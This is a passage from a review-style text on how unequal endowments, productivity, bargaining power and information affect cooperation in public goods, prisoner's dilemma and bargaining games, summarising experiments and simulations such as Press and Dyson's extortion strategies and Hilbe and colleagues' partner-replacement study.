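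Under the first reward rule, the players split a pool that grows in proportion to their contributions, as in the games so far. The table lists the five two-player versions and the threshold that the condition for full cooperation gives for each.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest w for full cooperation | Each player's payoff if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 24, 24 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 38.4 |
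| Unequal endowments | 36, 12 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 38.4 |
| Unequal productivity | 24, 24 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 38.4 |
| Aligned | 36, 12 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 42.0 |
| Misaligned | 36, 12 | 1.3, 1.9 | None | 34.8 |

Participants contributed about 70 percent of their endowments under full equality, unequal productivity and aligned inequality. They contributed significantly less when only endowments differed, and the least, about 55 percent, under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality produced the largest gain over the initial endowments because contributions were high and most of the coins came from the more productive player. It also reduced the gap between rich and poor the most, since the two players split the pool equally.

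Contributions were low under misaligned inequality because, if both players contribute everything, the richer one puts in 36 coins and gets back only 34.8. When only endowments differ, 20 rounds are long enough to sustain full cooperation, but the richer player gains only 2.4 coins per round from it, while the poorer one gains 26.4. Both players contributed everything in 26 percent of rounds in this treatment, compared with 44 percent under aligned inequality and 18 percent under misaligned inequality. The thresholds correctly predict which treatments had the lowest contributions, although over 20 rounds only misaligned inequality rules out full cooperation.

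In groups of four, with two players of each type, contributions were similar under full equality, aligned inequality and misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality still produced the largest gain because the more productive players held more of the coins.

### When the reward depends on reaching a threshold

Some joint projects, such as a flood wall, are worthless unless they reach a certain size. Under the second reward rule, each player received 20 coins if the pair's contributions, multiplied by productivity, reached a threshold, and nothing otherwise. The threshold was always half of what the pair could produce, so the players could reach it by each giving half of their endowment. Either both players had a productivity of 1, or one had a productivity of 3 and the other 1.

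Unequal endowments now lowered the total payoff, whether or not the more productive players received more. Pairs with equal endowments reached the threshold most often, even if one player was three times as productive. Pairs with unequal endowments did especially badly in the early rounds, when many contributed too little or too much. In groups of four, the problem persisted throughout the game.

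The two rules reward different kinds of behaviour. In the linear game, every extra coin adds to the pool, so it is obvious that the players together earn the most when both contribute everything. Full contribution also gives them equal payoffs, whatever they started with. A player who withholds coins hurts the partner, who can withhold coins in return, and participants contributed more after their partner had contributed more. Full contribution produces a larger total payoff if the more productive player is also the richer one.

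In the threshold game, coins beyond the threshold are wasted, and many combinations of contributions reach it exactly. The pair's main task is therefore to agree on who gives how much. When one player gives more, the partner can give less, so reciprocity plays little role, and players' contributions were only weakly or negatively related to what their partner had given before.

With endowments of 24 each and equal productivity, the natural contribution is 12 coins each, which is both an equal amount and an equal share of their endowments. With endowments of 36 and 12, the two rules require different contributions. Giving equal amounts, still 12 coins each, leaves the players with 44 and 20, while giving equal shares, 18 and 6 coins, leaves them with 38 and 26. Each player can defend the rule that suits them as fair, and they may miss the threshold until they settle on one.

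An earlier threshold experiment with 558 participants supports this explanation. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, found that pairs reached the threshold in about 90 percent of rounds when endowments were equal, and less often when they were unequal. Whether one player had twice or three times as much as the other made little difference. Most failures occurred because the richer player, or both players, gave less than half of their endowment. In a questionnaire, participants most often named equal shares as the fair rule, yet only about a quarter of the pairs with unequal endowments followed it.

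Participants also gave up money to keep contributions equal. When endowments were equal but productivities were 3 and 1, the more productive player could have reached the threshold of 48 alone by giving 16 coins. Most pairs instead gave 12 coins each, 24 in total. The cheaper solution would have left the less productive player much better off than the one who gave all the coins.

The evidence against unequal endowments in threshold games is somewhat narrower than the number of treatments suggests. Wang and colleagues reused the 2023 data for three of their five two-player threshold treatments, so the two papers are only partly independent. Their thresholds also favoured misaligned inequality. An aligned pair had to produce 60, which took at least 20 coins, for the same reward that a misaligned pair got for producing 36, which took at least 12. If both pairs had faced a threshold of 48, the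 aligned pair could have reached it with 16 coins, while the misaligned pair would have needed 24. The comparison in which only endowments differ avoids this problem, because the threshold was 24 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model in which players respond to their partner's last contribution and dislike unequal contributions. The best fit required only a dislike of unequal shares in the linear game, but a dislike of both unequal shares and unequal amounts in the threshold game, which is consistent with the idea that the two rules compete. The model has three adjustable numbers and only five average payoffs to match in each game, so a good fit is weak evidence. With one set of preferences for both games, the model overestimated how often pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold.

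### Free choice of partners

So far, the players could not choose their partners. When they can, rich and productive people are attractive partners, and they may prefer each other. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) tested this with 336 participants in groups of eight. Each participant received 75 or 25 coins per round and had a productivity of 1.7 or 1.3, and every group included two people of each of the four resulting types.

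Participants played 24 rounds of a linear public goods game in pairs. In half the groups, the experimenters rotated partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the other half, participants ranked the four types before every round, and a computer matched them by mutual preference. They could see a potential partner's endowment and productivity but not past behaviour.

Almost two thirds of first choices went to the rich and productive type. These players mostly chose each other and ended up together in 73 percent of rounds. Poor and unproductive players were paired with their own type in 67 percent of rounds, although they asked for this in only 17 percent.

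| | Rich and productive players' share | Poor and unproductive players' share | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial endowments | 38% | 12% | 0.25 |
| Earnings with assigned partners | 33.6% | 20.2% | 0.24 |
| Earnings with chosen partners | 51.8% | 9.0% | 0.44 |

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Over the game, the index fell slightly when partners were assigned and nearly doubled when players chose their own.

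Most of this effect follows from the way the game divides the pool. If everyone contributes everything, two rich and productive partners earn 127.5 coins each, and two poor and unproductive partners earn 32.5 each. In mixed pairs, all four would earn 80. The total is 320 coins either way, so sorting by itself only moves money from the poor to the rich. Consistent with this, Stallen and colleagues found no clear difference in average earnings between the two conditions.

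Participants' behaviour widened the gap. Under free choice, they contributed 71 percent of their endowments with a rich and productive partner and 51 percent with a poor and unproductive one. Two rich and productive players stayed together for 9.7 rounds on average, while a rich and productive player and a poor and unproductive one stayed together for 1.4. Each group had only two people of each type, so partners of the same type were always the same two people and had more opportunity to reciprocate.

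Free choice did help sustain cooperation, since contributions held steady with chosen partners but declined over time with assigned ones. The steady average combines a decline in groups recruited through Leiden University with a rise in the few recruited online. In other settings, partner choice can protect weak players from bullies. Here, a poor player could not become a more attractive partner by cooperating, because nobody could see a record of past contributions. A visible record might let poor but reliable players compete for better partners, a possibility Stallen and colleagues leave to future research.

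*Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice* reports that restricting players' choice of partner lowered overall cooperation and earnings. Participants with no stake in the outcome were more likely to accept this loss for the sake of equality, and they paired players with unequal endowments and productivities. Those who would play under the rules themselves tended to prefer whichever rule benefited them.

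## Unequal options to replace, leave or punish a partner

Stallen and colleagues gave every participant the same freedom to choose partners. In practice, one partner often has more freedom than the other. A landlord with a queue of applicants can replace a tenant within days, while the tenant may need months to find another flat. The landlord can therefore make the tenant pay on time, and can also neglect repairs without losing the tenant. The theory of extortion describes how one player can secure the other's cooperation while giving less in return.

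### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely. They found that one player, X, can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player, Y, does:

X's payoff − P = χ × (Y's payoff − P).

P is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor, which is greater than 1. X's gain over P is χ times Y's. Y does best by cooperating in every round, but this raises X's payoff more than Y's.

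The donation game, where P is 0, makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose that X returns Y's cooperation with probability q and always answers defection with defection. If Y cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, X cooperates in a fraction qy. X then earns (b − cq)y per round on average and Y earns (bq − c)y, so the extortion factor is

χ = (b − cq)/(bq − c).

The factor does not depend on y, so Y cannot change it by cooperating more or less. When q = 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat and the two payoffs are equal. The table gives average payoffs per round for b = 3 and c = 1 when Y always cooperates.

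| Chance that X returns cooperation (q) | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Combined payoff | Extortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 13 |

Each time X withholds help, X saves 1 and Y misses out on 3, so X always gains less than Y loses. X also has to keep q above c/b, which is one third here, or Y would lose by cooperating.

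In other prisoner's dilemmas, X's choice must depend on both players' last moves. Press and Dyson give an example in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 and the partner 0. To enforce a factor of 3, X can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only X cooperated, 7/26 after only Y cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. If Y always cooperates, X averages about 3.73 and Y about 1.91.

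Extortion is one of the zero-determinant strategies. The name comes from the proof, which expresses any weighted sum of the two payoffs and a constant as a ratio of determinants. One column of the determinant in the numerator depends only on X's probabilities. X can choose them so that this column equals another, which makes the determinant and therefore the weighted sum zero. X can use the same method to hold Y's payoff at any level between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, but not to fix its own payoff.

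### Why extortion rarely lasts between equals

If Y keeps changing its strategy to raise its own payoff, it ends up cooperating fully, as it did in all of Press and Dyson's simulations. But if Y expects X to respond to pressure, it may refuse to cooperate until X offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. At an extortion factor of 3 in the donation game, refusing lowers Y's payoff by 0.8 per round and X's by 2.4, so Y can hold out more easily than X. But holding out achieves nothing if X never changes strategy.

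Extortion also does badly when it becomes common. If two players each return only 60 percent of the other's cooperation, cooperation falls to zero and both earn the payoff of mutual defection. The same weakness appeared in a tournament of 204 strategies that Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. A strategy with an extortion factor of 2 outscored its opponent in 85 percent of its matches but came 200th in total score, because 65 percent of its rounds ended in mutual defection. Tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent and came 69th.

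The most successful strategies in the tournament cooperated with one another and extorted only weak strategies. This fits Adami and Hintze's earlier finding, summarized in *The Art of War*, that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution but can succeed if players can identify their opponents. In earlier experiments that Hilbe and colleagues review, people accepted lower payoffs during spells of mutual defection to deny an extortioner its extra gain.

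### The right to replace a partner

A player who can bring in someone else has much less to fear from such resistance. Hilbe and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 167 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. In each round, one "double player" per group played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players". Two cooperators got 30 cents each, two defectors got 10 cents each, and a lone defector got 50 cents while the partner got nothing. The game lasted 60 rounds, but participants knew only that there would be many.

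Seventeen groups played by these rules alone. Another 29 groups had a third single player, who sat out and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the two active single players with this person. Everyone saw everyone else's decisions, so the double player could tell how cooperative a substitute had been while active.

Hilbe and colleagues classified a double player as an extortioner if the double player cooperated at least 10 percent less than the single players and single players gained by cooperating, meaning that the most cooperative one earned more than the least cooperative one. With the right to replace a partner, 13 of 29 double players met both conditions, compared with 1 of 17 without it. Single players gained by cooperating in about three quarters of the groups, with or without the right. The right mainly made double players give less than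 they received. With it, 15 of 29 did so, compared with 3 of 17 without it.

The next table gives average cooperation rates and payoffs in cents per interaction.

| Groups | Double player's cooperation | Single players' cooperation | Double player's payoff | Single players' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No right to replace (17) | 39% | 42% | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Right to replace (29) | 45% | 55% | 24.3 | 19.4 |
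| Right to replace, extortioner (13) | 37% | 59% | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Right to replace, no extortioner (16) | 52% | 52% | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Cooperation was higher with the right to replace, and the combined payoff per interaction rose from 39.5 to 43.7 cents. The double player received 3.6 of the additional 4.2 cents. The single players' average leaves out the rounds they sat out. Including those rounds, the three single players earned an average of about 12.9 cents each per round, compared with 18.8 for single players who could not be replaced.

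Double players used the right selectively, replacing 51 percent of single players who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer and 17 percent of those who had cooperated more often. Relative performance also mattered, as they replaced 61 percent of those who had cooperated less than the other active player. In questionnaires, many of the replaced single players regretted their early defections. The few who tried to resist an extortioner were usually soon replaced.

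The extortioners returned cooperation in 43 percent of cases, while their partners returned it in 78 percent. Extortioners' cooperation also fell within each ten-round block, from 44 percent in the first five rounds to 30 percent in the last five. Single players' cooperation did not fall in this way, perhaps because they had the most to lose by retaliating just before the double player's next decision.

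Hilbe and colleagues' theoretical analysis explains why the right gives so much leverage. Without it, single players can guarantee themselves 10 cents per round by always defecting, so they will not accept less for long. When the right exists, a single player who defects may end up with nothing, so there can even be an equilibrium in which the double player defects in almost every round and both active single players always cooperate. Equal payoffs are still possible in both versions of the game.

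Equal payoffs were common. Of the 29 double players who could replace a partner, 16 did not extort, and their single players earned 22.1 cents, more than single players whose partner could not replace them. Extortion is less certain to have caused the extortioners' 5-cent advantage over other double players, because participants chose their own behaviour and some groups may have been easier to exploit. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the right to replace from that of competition among single players, since only the groups with the right had more single players than places.

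### The power to punish

A punished partner, unlike one who has been replaced, stays in the relationship and may hit back. In a 2015 experiment, Bone and colleagues randomly assigned 120 participants to be strong or weak punishers. Pairs played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gained 1 unit if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 3 units and the partner lost 2. After each round, either player could pay 1 unit to punish the other, who then lost 4 units if the punisher was strong and 1 if the punisher was weak. Each participant played one game with a partner of their own type and one with a partner of the other type. To prevent strong punishers from trapping their partners, anyone could sit out a round.

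In that game, players could only cooperate or defect, so a player who was already cooperating again could not respond to punishment by giving more. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) therefore ran a second experiment, also with 120 participants, reported in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*. Players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both earned 1 unit per second until one of them stopped, and the player who stopped first earned a 6-unit bonus. Strong punishment now cost the target 6 units.

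| | With a weak punisher | With a strong punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Weak punishers, share of rounds in which they cooperated (2015) | 70% | 77% |
| Strong punishers, share of rounds in which they cooperated (2015) | 78% | 84% |
| Weak punishers, median seconds of cooperation (2016) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Strong punishers, median seconds of cooperation (2016) | 3.2 | 3.9 |

In both experiments, weak and strong punishers cooperated more when their partner was a strong punisher. Strong punishers cooperated about as much as their weak partners, so their advantage did not lead to the one-sided cooperation that the right to replace a partner often produced.

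In 2015, strong punishers who had cooperated punished a weak partner's defection 59 percent of the time, but actual punishment did not noticeably raise the partner's cooperation in the next round. Defectors responded instead to whether the other player had cooperated, switching to cooperation in 48 percent of cases if so and in 10 percent if the other player had defected too. Between two strong punishers, punishment even seemed to reduce cooperation. After defecting against a cooperative partner, 22 percent of players returned to cooperation if they were punished and 71 percent if they were not. Part of this gap may reflect existing hostility, since players chose when to punish.

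Strong punishers also faced retaliation. In 2015, after a strong partner had punished them for defecting, players punished that partner in the next round in more than a fifth of the cases in which the partner cooperated. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher. In 2016, players retaliated against both strong and weak punishers, and punishment again did not make them more cooperative.

Bone and colleagues measured how punishment affected the target's behaviour rather than the punisher's earnings, because they consider laboratory payoffs too dependent on the experimenter's choices. Punishers spent a unit and risked retaliation without getting more cooperation in the next round. Cooperation was higher with strong punishers, which suggests that the threat of punishment may encourage cooperation even when actual punishment does not.

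The size of the penalty may explain some of this. In the 2015 game, a defector who exploited a strong punisher and then suffered the penalty ended the round with −1, worse than the 1 unit from mutual cooperation. But the punisher ended with −3, so a player who mainly wanted to beat the partner could still prefer to defect. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, a single player who lost their place earned nothing while on the bench and could not retaliate.

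### Avoiding a powerful partner

The right to sit out a round gave weak punishers a limited defence. In 2015, they sat out 19 percent of their rounds with strong punishers, while the strong punishers sat out only 4 percent. Players sat out more often after being punished, so some seem to have escaped further penalties by withdrawing instead of cooperating. However, sitting out earned them nothing and appeared to make a defecting partner less likely to cooperate again.

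Leaving is more useful when there is someone else to turn to. *Avoiding the bullies* (2021) explores this with simulated populations, typically of 20 individuals. In each round, every individual visits another, and the two each choose to be aggressive or to defer. If one is aggressive and the other defers, the aggressor gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both defer, each gets 0.6. If both are aggressive, the higher-ranked one gets an amount f between 0 and 1, and the other gets nothing.

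When rank makes little difference, the population settles on a convention that avoids fights, such as visitors being aggressive and hosts deferring. If individuals meet at random, the convention begins to fail once f reaches 0.4. The top-ranked individual then gets at least as much from fighting as from deferring, and becomes a bully who is aggressive in both roles. Near f = 0.7, the convention collapses, and the upper half of the ranking is always aggressive while the lower half always defers.

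In the second model, individuals learn from experience whom to visit and stop visiting bullies. At most about a fifth of the population turns into bullies, and the rest keep the convention even when f is close to 1. Low-ranked individuals earn the most because they host many visitors and collect 0.4 from each. They don't have to organize against the bullies or even talk to one another. The result holds even if individuals learn about partners much more slowly than they learn how to behave.

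In the third model, rank depends on accumulated earnings. Popular hosts rise in the ranking, become aggressive, lose their visitors and fall again. Everyone passes through this cycle, so long-run earnings even out. About 11 percent of meetings still end in fights, compared with 31 percent when partners meet at random and ranks are fixed. The remaining fights occur because visitors need time to discover who has become aggressive.

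Isolating bullies gives others only limited protection, because bullies can still visit and hosts cannot turn them away. Isolated bullies lose only the income from receiving visitors. A host who defers to a bully earns 0.4, which is better than having no visitor. The models therefore don't cover relationships in which dealing with a bully leaves the weaker party worse off than being alone.

In Stallen and colleagues' experiment, free choice of partners hurt those with the least to offer, but in these simulations low-ranked individuals are attractive partners because they give way.

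### Outside options and the division of gains

A player who can do well without an agreement usually gets better terms within it. Economists often study this with the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim part of a resource. If the claims fit together, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets a fallback payoff. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, describe John Nash's 1950 solution, which chooses the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximize

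(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks. When the players divide 10 units, each receives their own fallback plus half of what remains. With fallbacks of 4 and 0, 6 units remain, so the players get 7 and 3.

Nash's solution assumes two rational bargainers, but societies also have customs about who gets more. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, modelled how such customs might develop between two groups that learn from experience, using senior and junior academics as an example. In O’Connor, in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, she describes the three advantages they studied:

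- A better fallback if bargaining fails. A failed project may hardly matter to a professor but could end a student's career.
- More income from other sources. A professor with many projects depends less on any one of them.
- A better outside option, meaning a higher payoff from not entering the bargain at all, such as working alone.

The first two made a group more likely to end up with the larger share, and the third made it less likely to end up with the smaller one.

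The better fallback helps a player by changing what players learn. In an example by LaCroix and O'Connor, players can claim 4, 5 or 6 of 10 units, and one player's last four partners claimed 5, 6, 6 and 6. With a fallback of 0, the player would have earned 16 in total by always claiming 4, 5 by always claiming 5, and nothing by always claiming 6, so the player learns to accept the small share. With a fallback of 4, the same claims would have earned 16, 17 and 16, so the player claims 5. The partners then find that large claims sometimes fail and may lower them. O'Connor (2022) explains in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that players with good fallbacks move towards low demands more slowly because they lose little when a bargain fails.

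The advantage can also spread to people who have no better fallback. LaCroix and O'Connor found that a single powerful member could improve a whole group's prospects, because outsiders applied what they had learned from that person to the others. In one version, individuals met at random for 100 rounds and then kept a permanent partner. In the group with a few powerful members, 31 percent of the other members ended up claiming the large share, twice as many as without a power difference. When permanent partnerships formed at the start, only the powerful members benefited.

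A group that gets better terms now can also use them to improve its fallback for later. In a model that O'Connor describes, this feedback always gave one group a lasting advantage, usually the group that started with more power. Without the feedback, the outcome of a single round of learning is less predictable, and the powerful group sometimes ends up with less by chance.

People do not always press their advantage as far as these models predict. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), participants earned their fallbacks and responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. The double players who chose not to extort also held back.

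### When a one-sided option improves cooperation but worsens its division

Outside options also limit extortion. In the earlier donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, if Y could earn f per round elsewhere, Y stays only if bq − c is at least f, where q is the fraction of Y's cooperation that X returns. X therefore has to return at least a fraction (c + f)/b. The table shows the most X can take without driving Y away.

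| What Y can earn elsewhere (f) | Share of Y's cooperation that X must return | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.33 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

A better alternative for Y raises both the combined payoff and Y's share, because X has to cooperate more often to keep Y. X's right to replace Y works in the opposite direction, because it leaves Y with a worse alternative, while a willing substitute gives X an alternative to a deadlock with Y. Y then has a strong reason to cooperate, and X has less reason to.

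A one-sided option is therefore most likely to raise cooperation when its holder uses it against partners who cooperate too little and cannot retaliate. The right to replace a partner met both conditions in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, but players who were punished could still respond. The division of payoffs worsens for the partner if the partner also has no good alternative and the holder can defect without risking a similar loss.

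Even then, the effect depends largely on who holds the option. In Majeski's simulations, the right to refuse a partner helped cooperation spread because cooperative agents held it. Thirteen of the double players got more cooperation than they gave by using their right, and their partners earned less than single players whose partner had no such right. Where the other 16 held the same right, payoffs were equal and both sides earned more.

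## Unequal information and memory

A garage knows at once whether a customer has paid, but the customer may not find out for years whether the garage changed the brake fluid. The customer is free to go elsewhere, but has no reason to do so until something seems wrong. One player may know four things that the other does not, and each supports a different step of reciprocity:

- The payoffs. Without them, a player cannot tell whether cooperation is worthwhile for the partner, or whether a defection reflects greed or a high cost.
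- The state of the environment, meaning the conditions that currently determine how much help is worth. Without it, a player cannot fit the response to the circumstances.
- The other player's last move. Without it, a player cannot reward cooperation or answer a defection.
- The longer history. Without it, a player can still respond, but cannot tell a single lapse from a habit.

Most studies give information to both players or withhold it from both. They show how strongly cooperation depends on that information, but not what happens when only one player has it.

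### When only one player sees the other's last move

Let the garage be player A and the customer player B in a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, so that they meet ten times on average. A sees what B did in the previous round. B never sees A's moves, and it learns its own payoff only at the end because it could work out A's moves from round-by-round payoffs. The table gives the expected total payoffs, with A's first.

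| | B always cooperates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A plays tit-for-tat | 20, 20 | −1, 3 |
| A always defects | 30, −10 | 0, 0 |

In both columns, A earns more by defecting. The same is true for any other pattern B might follow, because each defection saves A 1 and does not affect B's later moves. A longer relationship does not change this, however close w is to 1. A, the unobserved player, therefore has no selfish reason to cooperate.

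B would have a good reason to cooperate if A played tit-for-tat, since B would then earn 20 instead of 3. But B can expect a selfish A to defect, so B defects too. A's advantage in information leaves it with 0, whereas two players who could see each other's moves might have earned 20 each.

Occasional checks can solve the problem. Suppose that B discovers A's move in a random fraction m of the rounds, and stops cooperating for good after discovering a defection. By defecting once, A gains c but risks, with probability m, losing all later gains from cooperation, which are worth w(b − c)/(1 − w). A does better by cooperating if

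m > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

B needs to check only about 6 percent of the rounds when w = 0.9, but half of them when w = 0.5.

Angelovski and Di Cagno ran a public goods experiment in which each participant played one game with the neighbour on their left and another with the neighbour on their right. In some groups, two members received no feedback about their own payoffs or their neighbours' contributions. Their neighbours exploited them, and cooperation fell across the whole neighbourhood. Cooperation also fell in groups where two members were instead less productive, but there the decline began with those members' own low contributions.

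In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) simulated how players with unequal memories learn when paired in donation games that never end. An unconditional player remembers nothing and cooperates at a fixed rate, while a reactive player remembers the partner's last move. Both learn by comparing their strategy with random alternatives, like the simulated players of Hübner and colleagues. When the two meet, only the reactive player can respond to the other's moves, much as if only that player could see what the other did.

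With b = 1, c = 0.2 and strong selection, the reactive player earned 0.25 per round and the unconditional player 0.14. These payoffs imply that the reactive player cooperated about 20 percent of the time and the unconditional player about 29 percent. Cooperation was more common between two reactive players, at 48 percent, and rarer between two unconditional players, at 5 percent.

Some cooperation survives, contrary to what the example may suggest, probably because these players keep changing their strategies. When the unconditional player almost always defects, the reactive player loses almost nothing by being willing to return cooperation, and may become so by chance. The unconditional player then gains by cooperating more, until the reactive player learns to stop returning it. The reactive player's advantage also depends on strong selection. When payoffs had less influence on learning,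 the unconditional player earned more.

### Unequal memory

Press and Dyson argued that remembering more rounds than the partner does brings no advantage if the partner has a fixed strategy that depends only on the last round. The other player can influence such a partner only through how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, so a strategy with a one-round memory and the same four frequencies would earn just as much. Nowak calls sets of strategies with this property payoff-complete, meaning that against any member of the set, a strategy from outside can be replaced by one from inside that earns the same.

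The argument does not cover partners who learn. Schmid and colleagues therefore included a third type of player, who remembers both players' last moves and can tell whether a partner defected after the player's own defection. The table gives the payoff per round to the player on the left for b = 1 and c = 0.5, again with strong selection.

| | Partner remembers both last moves | Partner is reactive |
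|---|---|---|
| Player who remembers both last moves | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| Reactive player | 0.142 | 0.114 |

A reactive player earns more than one with the longer memory against either type of partner, but two players with the longer memory earn more than two reactive players. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma. If memory evolves, the longer memory dies out at this cost of cooperation, but it can persist at lower costs, such as c = 0.2.

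The longer memory is a handicap because it makes good strategies harder to find. A reactive strategy consists of two probabilities, one for each possible last move by the partner, and a strategy that uses both players' last moves consists of four. Four random numbers rarely produce a strategy that almost always cooperates or almost always defects, so players with more memory are slower to stop a partner from exploiting them. Schmid and colleagues tested this by drawing four numbers for every player and averaging them for those with less memory. Extreme strategies then became rare for everyone, the players with the longer memory did best, and the dilemma vanished. It returned when players with less memory used the most extreme of their numbers instead of the average.

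People, however, do not choose strategies by drawing random numbers. In experiments that Schmid and colleagues review, participants who had to memorize something else during a repeated prisoner's dilemma did worse than those who could concentrate on the game.

Memory also affects whom players imitate. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, limited every player's memory of payoffs equally, so their model has no asymmetry. When players compared only their payoffs from the last round instead of their long-run averages, cooperation fell from 52 to 37 percent at b/c = 3 and from 98 to 51 percent at b/c = 10. A defector that has just exploited someone looks successful, even if most of its earlier partners gave it nothing. When players remembered two or three recent payoffs, cooperation came close to its level under long-run averages.

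### Knowledge of changing conditions

In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) asked whether players cooperate more if they know the state of their environment. A player who cooperates always gives up 1 unit of payoff, and the partner gains 1.8 in good conditions and 1.3 in poor ones. The players' behaviour determines which conditions come next. Either both players know the current conditions or neither does.

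In one of their games, any defection in good conditions leads to a single round of poor conditions. Informed players learned to cooperate, while uninformed players mostly defected. The best cooperative strategy available to uninformed players was win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. A player who defects against this strategy earns 1.8, then 0 in a round of mutual defection, and then cooperation resumes. Two rounds of cooperation would have earned only 1.6, so defecting is worthwhile.

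Informed players can prolong the punishment by waiting until conditions are poor for the second time before cooperating again. A defector then earns 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3, a total of 2.1, compared with 3.2 from four rounds of cooperation.

A small change to the rules reverses the result. If poor conditions last until at least one player cooperates, win-stay, lose-shift works without any information about the conditions. A defector earns 1.8, 0 and 0.3 over three rounds, less in total than the 2.4 from steady cooperation. Under this rule, informed players cooperated less than uninformed ones, because they drifted towards slightly different strategies that defectors could eventually invade. Kleshnina and colleagues call this a benefit of ignorance. They found a sizeable benefit in only two of the 64 games in which the players' moves and the current conditions fully determine the next conditions.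 Information helped in most of the others where it made a difference.

Kleshnina and colleagues leave one-sided information to future research, but their first game shows how it could disrupt cooperation. Suppose one player uses the informed strategy, the other uses win-stay, lose-shift, and one of them defects by mistake. Both defect in the next round. The uninformed player then tries to resume cooperation while the informed player is still punishing, and this failed attempt restarts the sequence. From then on, the uninformed player cooperates every second round and the informed player never does. The informed player averages 0.9 per round, more than the 0.8 from mutual cooperation, while the uninformed player loses an average of 0.5. The uninformed player would do better to stop cooperating, which would also end the informed player's gain.

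#### Taking turns

Timing also affects what players know. In a one-round sequential game, like those of Ahn and colleagues, only the second mover sees the other player's choice before acting. In a repeated game, the first mover sees the second mover's choice before the next turn, so neither is better informed for long.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025) studied such turn-taking in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*. Earlier models with fixed conditions had found about as much cooperation when players took turns as when they moved at the same time. Sun and colleagues let the players' moves change the conditions, and found that taking turns generally lowered cooperation. They argue that conditions can differ between the two players' turns, so a defector may leave the partner with more of the damage.

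The exception was an environment in which every defection makes conditions poor for the next turn, and cooperation after an earlier defection only sometimes restores good conditions. With a cost of 1 and benefits of 2 and 1.5, players in one such environment cooperated 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in permanently good conditions and 13 percent in permanently poor ones.

If the difference between the two benefits exceeds the cost of cooperating, neither player in a cooperating pair gains by defecting, even if the partner ignores the defection. The defector saves that cost, but the partner's next act of help loses more than that in value. Such an environment could therefore deter even a player whose defections go unnoticed.

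### Knowledge of the payoffs

When payoffs are equal, showing them to both players raises cooperation. Rapoport and Chammah found in 1965 that participants who saw the payoff table cooperated 46 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those who learned the payoffs by playing. In *A Description–Experience Gap in Social Interactions*, Martin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) separated this effect from the effect of seeing the partner's moves. They had 240 people play 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, and both members of a pair always had the same information.

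| What both players knew | Cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated | Cooperation after the partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own moves and payoffs | 21% | 6% | 27% |
| Also that they had a partner | 21% | 6% | 22% |
| Also the partner's moves and payoffs | 31% | 20% | 47% |
| Also the full payoff table | 43% | 34% | 57% |

Players cooperated more when they could see their partner's moves and payoffs, and more still when they also had the payoff table, although they could have worked out its contents by watching. Merely knowing that they had a partner made no difference. Cooperation declined over time in the two groups with the least information and rose in the other two. Martin and colleagues did not assign participants to the groups at random, but they spread each group's sessions across the study to limit the resulting bias.

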